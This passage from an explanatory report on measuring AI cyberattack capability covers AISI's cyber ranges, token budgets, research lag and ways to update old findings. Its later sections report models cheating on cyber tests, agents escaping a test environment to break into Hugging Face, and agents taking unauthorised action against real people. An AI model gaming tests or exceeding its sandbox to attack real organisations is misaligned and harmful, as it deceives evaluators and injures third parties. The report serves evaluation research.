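How far they exceeded it is unclear. If the six long tasks were a random sample of similar ones, solving all six would be compatible with a success rate of only 61% on such tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could then be below eight hours. It could also be far above 12 hours, because AISI lacks longer tasks on which the model might start to fail.

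If the model's horizon were eight hours, the horizon would have doubled every 1.4 months since Sonnet 4.5. A prediction for the next model using that rate would be based on two models and six tasks. AISI could not say whether the two new models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

### How the token budget changes the gap

AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

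*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect using AISI's results for ten models, from o3 to the newer version of Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts at each of 71 CTFs, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the largest budget.

"Still improving" has a precise and rather generous meaning here. McFadyen and colleagues calculated

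growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2),

which is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase would add if the score kept rising at that pace. They counted a model as improving if the result was at least 1 point. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, a gain of 0.3 points is enough. With 355 attempts per model, two late successes would produce it. The finding therefore shows that AISI hadn't reached the limit of any model, but some models may have been close to theirs.

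On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer Mythos Preview at a high level with few steps left to complete.

McFadyen and colleagues measured three things to find out how newer models improve. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five attempts. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within the model's reach. Efficiency is higher when the model needs fewer output tokens for a solution.

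Newer models had better reach, reliability and efficiency on the CTFs, and the gains in reach and reliability were larger on the harder tasks. The efficiency gain was similar when the researchers compared only tasks that every model could solve, so it didn't come from differences in which tasks the models solved. Efficiency improved less consistently on the five benchmarks from other fields, with no significant change on two of them.

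Reach and reliability overlap. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, while a model that solves it in half of attempts has an 81% chance. The second model would probably get credit for greater reach, although both can do the task.

These measures help explain why a low token budget can hide a gap between generations. Suppose two models both solve 30 of 100 tasks quickly, and the newer one can solve another 30 if it has 10 million tokens for each. Both score 30% with a limit of 2 million tokens per task, but the newer one scores 30 points higher with a limit of 50 million.

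A low budget can also exaggerate the gap. If the older model could solve the same extra tasks, but needed 20 million tokens where the newer one needs 1 million, the gap would be 30 points at the low limit and zero at the high one. The newer model's only advantage would be efficiency. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, low budgets seem to hide the gap more than they exaggerate it, because newer models solved more of the hardest tasks and benefited more than older ones from large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

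McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing all models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve of performance against budget. METR (2026) similarly considers a single score adequate if a larger budget hardly changes the result, but not if it improves the result substantially.

The study also suggests that findings about repeated attempts may not apply to newer models. On all five non-cyber benchmarks, newer models benefited less from dividing a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, and they often made better use of one long attempt. Most of the Princeton gain came from repeated attempts by an older model. However, the study did not test whether the benefit also shrinks on cyber tasks, and the Princeton agent's total budget grew with the number of attempts.

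### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models by the summer of 2026, and AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The new range has stricter access controls and automated protection on its computers, and AISI did not plant a route to the target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

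Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, report the results, which AISI published in December 2026:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

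(A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault.)

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. Yet its success rate on Zero Energy was zero, while GPT-6 Astra's was 100%. In Irregular's tests, the rate rose only from 15% for Sol to 38% for Astra. Both results can be accurate, because the success rate on a single range can jump from one extreme to the other when a model acquires the last skill it needs. Irregular's larger and more varied set of tests gives a better idea of the average improvement.

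By contrast, the two Astra models always succeeded, so only time and cost distinguish them on these tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time and cost 61% less than the other, but its median attempt still used 73 million tokens, 29 times the limit AISI applies when calculating time horizons.

A configuration error gave the models access to the range's internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. This made the range easier than AISI intended and a weaker test of whether a model could break in from outside. The comparison between models is still fair if Sol had the same advantage. The next version will test models separately with and without this access.

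Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. These forecasts underestimated progress, as did the failed extrapolation from Sonnet 4.5. That is a reason to doubt forecasts based on older cyber results, but a few errors within one year aren't enough to estimate how large the next one will be.

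### Missing defenders and real intrusions

The most important omission from all three ranges is a security team that responds to the attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave CTFs' poor representation of defensive monitoring as one reason for moving beyond them. Unlike the two older ranges, Zero Energy has automated protection, but no person or AI system investigates alarms and expels the intruder.

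Even occasional detection could make long attacks much less likely to succeed. If a model always completes a 32-step range when nobody is watching, but defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, it would finish only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attempts. With a 1% chance at each step, it would finish about 72%. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for current models. Speed also matters, because defenders would have had almost two days to notice a typical attack by GPT-6 Astra but only about 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

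Other features of Zero Energy made the attack easier. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. But the range could be harder to attack than a typical company's network in some ways. It had no neglected old systems and no staff to deceive, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI also expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results.

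Haigh concludes that the tests don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. That judgement depends as much on how poorly many networks are protected as on the models' abilities, and the NCSC is in a good position to make it. He expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027, because they have not been far behind the best closed models.

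A high score can also overstate skill if the model broke the rules of the test. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (The Decoder, 2026) reports AISI's finding that five models tried prohibited shortcuts in 8% to 14% of cyber test runs. AISI warns that its monitoring may have missed some cases. The rates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed by less than 3 percentage points, so cheating is unlikely to explain a large gap between their scores. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often.

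In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation went beyond the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

This is direct evidence that AI agents can break into a real company whose systems nobody had prepared as an exercise. It weakens the argument that success on simulated networks may mean nothing outside them. But one intrusion can't show how often such attacks would succeed, or against what level of defence. The intrusion also involved hundreds of agents, so it doesn't show what one agent could have done alone, which is what AISI's ranges measure.

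AISI reports that during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets an organisation through software it relies on. AISI ran every Zero Energy test without internet access.

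## How to carry an old finding forward to a newer model

AISI repeats its tests when new models appear, but most researchers test a few models once and publish. Readers therefore often have to apply a finding to a newer model that nobody tested. The gap between the tested models and the newer one is wider if the tested models were already behind the best ones, which seems to be common.

### How far published tests trail the frontier

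*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) screened 112,303 records of papers published since 2022 and kept 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest model available at the time of the tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 12,668 papers where this comparison was possible.

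The research group Epoch AI calculates this index from benchmarks in coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks for agents. Few models have taken every benchmark, so Epoch uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. In the simplest version of the method,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

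A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a high score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch set the arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The size of the gap depends on when the tests took place, and most papers don't say. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search for a date, only 18% gave one. For the rest, they assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, and they also tried other delays:

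| Time between tests and publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be zero | 14.84 points |
| Assumed to be 180 days | 10.45 points |
| Assumed to be 365 days | 3.83 points |
| Known, because the paper gives the test date | 3.52 points |

(The first three rows use the real date where a paper gives one. The last row covers only the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model in the index.)

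Assuming a longer delay makes the gap smaller, because the best models were weaker at the earlier date. Assuming a year brings the median close to the result for papers with known dates. Real delays may be nearer to a year than to six months, in which case 10.45 is much too high.

But papers that give a date may differ from those that don't. In medicine 28% of papers gave one, compared with 5% in coding. The papers with searchable text also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap has been growing by about 4 points a year. Applying the 180-day assumption to the 746 papers and comparing the result with their real dates would help separate these explanations. Until that is done, it seems safe to say that the typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, but we can't say how far behind it was.

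A gap in points can be converted to years by dividing it by the yearly growth of the best score, which Epoch puts at 14 to 15 points in recent years. A gap of 10.45 points is then about eight to nine months, and a gap of 3.52 points is about three months. This is the time since the best models passed the tested model's level, which can differ from the tested model's age because a small, cheap model can already be a year behind when it is released.

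The gap is larger by the time a paper is published, because better models come out after the tests. On publication day it is roughly the 14.84 points in the table, which correspond to about a year.

### Why the figure may not fit cybersecurity

Gringras and Salahshoor sorted papers into medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and "other", so they have no separate result for security. The median gap varied by field, from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to nearly 13 in education.

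*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine methodological problems. Every paper had at least one. More than a fifth extended their conclusions to models they had not tested, and more than a fifth did not identify the tested model precisely. Both problems make it harder to apply a result to a newer model. *Chasing Shadows* did not measure how old the tested models were, but it is the closest audit of security research on that question.

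A general index may also be a poor guide to skill at cyberattacks. Epoch warns that highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their field, which could apply to a model fine-tuned for penetration testing. The index doesn't measure whether a model refuses a request. A small rise in general ability can also produce a large jump on a particular task, as may have happened on Zero Energy.

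The gap varies even within cybersecurity. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on a long cyber range than on short tasks, so eight to nine months is only a rough starting point for a security paper. That is still a long time in this field, because at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that a model can complete would grow about three and a half times.

### Why careful studies often test old models

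*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measured the age of models in days instead of index points. Among 40 publications from July 2025 to July 2026, the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the results appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Iacono chose the 40 by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so they don't represent the whole field. Still, the newest models in RAND's trial were about nine months old at publication, close to the overall median.

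The contrast between study designs is sharper in the medical literature. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research. The median randomised trial tested a 21-month-old model, while the median preprint tested a 3-month-old one.

Good trials probably test older models because the precautions that make them convincing take time. Researchers have to write a protocol, get approval, recruit participants, follow them and go through peer review, which takes one to two years in medicine. They also have good reason not to switch to a newer model halfway, because participants in the same group would then receive different treatments.

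Bin Tareaf and colleagues disagree, concluding that trials lag mainly because of the models researchers choose rather than the time trials take. They found that 62% of the trials, but only 16% of the preprints, tested model families that developers had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, trials did not use noticeably older models than studies with other designs.

Their evidence for this is weak. It covers only 22 trials of families still in development, and their method assumes that every study used the newest version of its model family available at publication. The method would treat a trial that spent two years on the original GPT-4 as a trial of the latest version of GPT-4, which hides the delay in question. It also counts a trial that began with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and appeared in 2025 as a study of a discontinued family, although the model was current when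 the trial began. Slow research and poor choices probably both contribute.

Researchers can choose the newest model when they register an uplift trial, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced later. The results of participants without AI don't depend on which model the others use, so researchers could keep the exercises and the control group's results, and recruit only a new AI group for each new model. This works only if the new participants and their ordinary tools are similar to those in the original trial. If search engines have improved since then, comparing against the old control group will make the new model look better than it is.

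Developers can avoid most of the delay because they have a model before anyone else. Meta published its trial of Llama 3 405B the same month it released the model.

### What old results can still tell us

Iacono argues that age alone does not invalidate a finding. An old result is still evidence about the system the researchers tested, but it may apply to fewer of the systems now in use. Claims about what AI can or cannot do become outdated quickly, while findings about people may last longer. Nobody has validated this proposed distinction, but it works well for Meta's trial. No novice in the trial gained full control of a machine, but that result describes people using a 2024 chatbot for an hour. The trial also found that participants' opinions of the model were a poor guide to their results. That finding is more likely to be true today because it is mostly about people.

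For claims about capability, it matters a great deal whether the old model succeeded or failed. Suppose that a newer model is at least as good as an older one at a given task in the same test set-up. In symbols,

p(new) ≥ p(old),

where p is the success rate. Any lower bound on the old model's success rate is then also a lower bound for the new one, but an upper bound on the old model's rate tells us nothing about the new one's maximum. For the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 95% interval ran from about 7% to 65%. A stronger successor should succeed at least 7% of the time, and nothing in the result prevents it from succeeding every time.

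#### When a success doesn't carry over

The inequality can fail for several reasons, even if the newer model has more skill:

- **Refusals.** A newer model may decline a request that the older one accepted. The user may not even get an answer from the model they chose. As Iacono notes, Anthropic can send requests that trigger the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.
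- **Patched targets.** GPT-4's exploits from 2024 should fail on systems whose owners have since installed the fixes. The skill may carry over to other unpatched systems, while the particular attack does not.
- **Leaked answers.** A model that remembers a solution has not shown that it can solve similar problems. When Evertz and colleagues put 20% of the test data into a model's fine-tuning material, its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

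Newer models also aren't always better, as the comparison of gpt-oss with the older o3 showed. Even a generally stronger successor can do worse in a particular set-up. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved three fewer challenges than GPT-5. That difference could be chance, but it means the newer model failed at least three challenges that GPT-5 had solved.

The rule is also less reliable for uplift than for autonomous capability, because uplift is a difference between two groups. Suppose novices succeed 20% of the time with a search engine and 40% with a model. Two years later, a better model raises their success rate to 60%, but the search engine now has AI features and the control group reaches 50%. Measured uplift has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10, even though the model is better.

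#### When a failure does carry over

An old failure sets no ceiling for later models. OpenAI's testers couldn't get GPT-4 to build working exploits, but GPT-6 Astra later did so.

Some failures carry over to every later model only because the test is broken. Future models will presumably fail the InterCode exercise whose server no longer exists, however skilled they are.

Cooling Tower is a better test of the rule because the task was possible. Predicting that each model would fail like the one before would have been correct for the models in AISI's March study and the first version of Mythos Preview, but wrong for the next version of Mythos Preview. A run of failures can therefore be a fair guide to the next model for a long time without showing when the run will end.

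It helps to know why the old model failed. General improvements may fix a tendency to give up early, as gpt-oss did, and a refusal may not reflect the model's skill at all.

### Re-running the tasks

The most direct way to update a finding is to give the old tasks to a new model. This can be cheap when the model works alone; RAND's re-test cost less than $20. Yet only three of the 40 publications in Iacono's audit had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

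To save effort, Iacono suggests re-testing a small subset of cases that researchers choose in advance as the most likely to change the conclusion. These could be difficult tasks, important types of failure or cases near a threshold. This is a sensible way to check whether a claim such as "no model can do this" is still true, but using the subset to measure progress can be badly misleading.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If it attempts each task once, it will fail about 70 of them. If researchers later re-test it on only those 70, it will solve about 21, and its score on them will rise from 0% to 30% even though the model hasn't improved. A newer model's gain on those tasks would be inflated in the same way.

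Re-running an old test on a newer model can also mislead if the set-up has changed, if the tasks are in the model's training data, or if they are too easy for it.

### Testing the old and new models side by side

Running both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget, avoids most of these problems. In the example above, the old model would also solve about 21 of the 70 tasks on a second try, so the apparent gap between the models would disappear.

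For autonomous capability, testing both the old and new models costs little more than testing the new one alone. Human trials are much more expensive. If 40% of novices succeeded with the old model and 50% with the new one, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the statistical power formula used for RAND's trial. That is 770 people before adding a control group without AI.

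Researchers can't test the two models side by side if the developer has withdrawn the old one. Even when they can, the shared set-up or token budget may suit one model better than the other.

Testing the new model alone on the exercises from an old human trial is cheaper than running a new trial, and can help researchers decide whether to pay for one. If the new model solves no exercises that the old model couldn't, a new trial may be low priority, although people could still benefit from better explanations. If it solves all of them, a small trial may be enough.

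### Predicting from general capability

If nobody can run the tasks, a researcher can try to predict the result. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this for Cybench in two steps. They first predicted how highly the best models would rank on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers:

rating = c × release date + d.

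They then predicted the benchmark score from the rating:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b)).

The constants a, b, c and d come from the results of existing models. The second formula is an S-shaped curve, which keeps the score between 0% and 100%.

Pimpale and colleagues checked the method by using older models to predict the scores of newer ones on six benchmarks. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, which is fairly good. However, the benchmarks covered areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions, and none tested security or the ability to act as an agent.

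For January 2026, the method predicted a Cybench score of 55% with a simple agent and 66% with the best available set-ups. The closest comparison is from April 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it attempted. Even if it had failed the five tasks that Anthropic left out, its score would have been 87.5%.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the forecast was too low. A fair check would use the best score from January, the forecast date, but Mythos Preview appeared three months later and was an unusually large advance. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models use more computation on each task. AISI's extrapolation of cyber time horizons was too low.

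Prediction takes almost no effort once the data exist, and it is the only one of these methods that works before a model's release. Its main weakness is that it relies on the past relationship between general ability and cyber skill continuing. Votes on chat answers are a particularly indirect measure of cyber skill, since people can prefer a model's answers for reasons unrelated to hacking. A forecast for the best model is also of little use for judging weaker ones, some of which still did poorly on Cybench in 2026. A prediction can help evaluators decide which tests to run first, but it is a poor reason to declare a model safe.

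### Writing a claim that can age

Many findings become misleading only because of how people word them. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, although each paper had tested particular models. Iacono recommends stating the exact model, date and test set-up in the claim itself, and adding a note about newer models. A claim about uplift also needs to include the tasks and the users.

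RAND's trial could easily turn into this headline:

> AI does not help novices carry out cyberattacks.

A version that names what the researchers tested is longer, but later models can't make it false:

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave novices up to eight hours to attempt three chains of attack exercises against undefended targets. Some could use o3, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots, with the normal safeguards on. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was an estimated 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for those without it, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. The trial did not test AI agents or any model released after August 2025.
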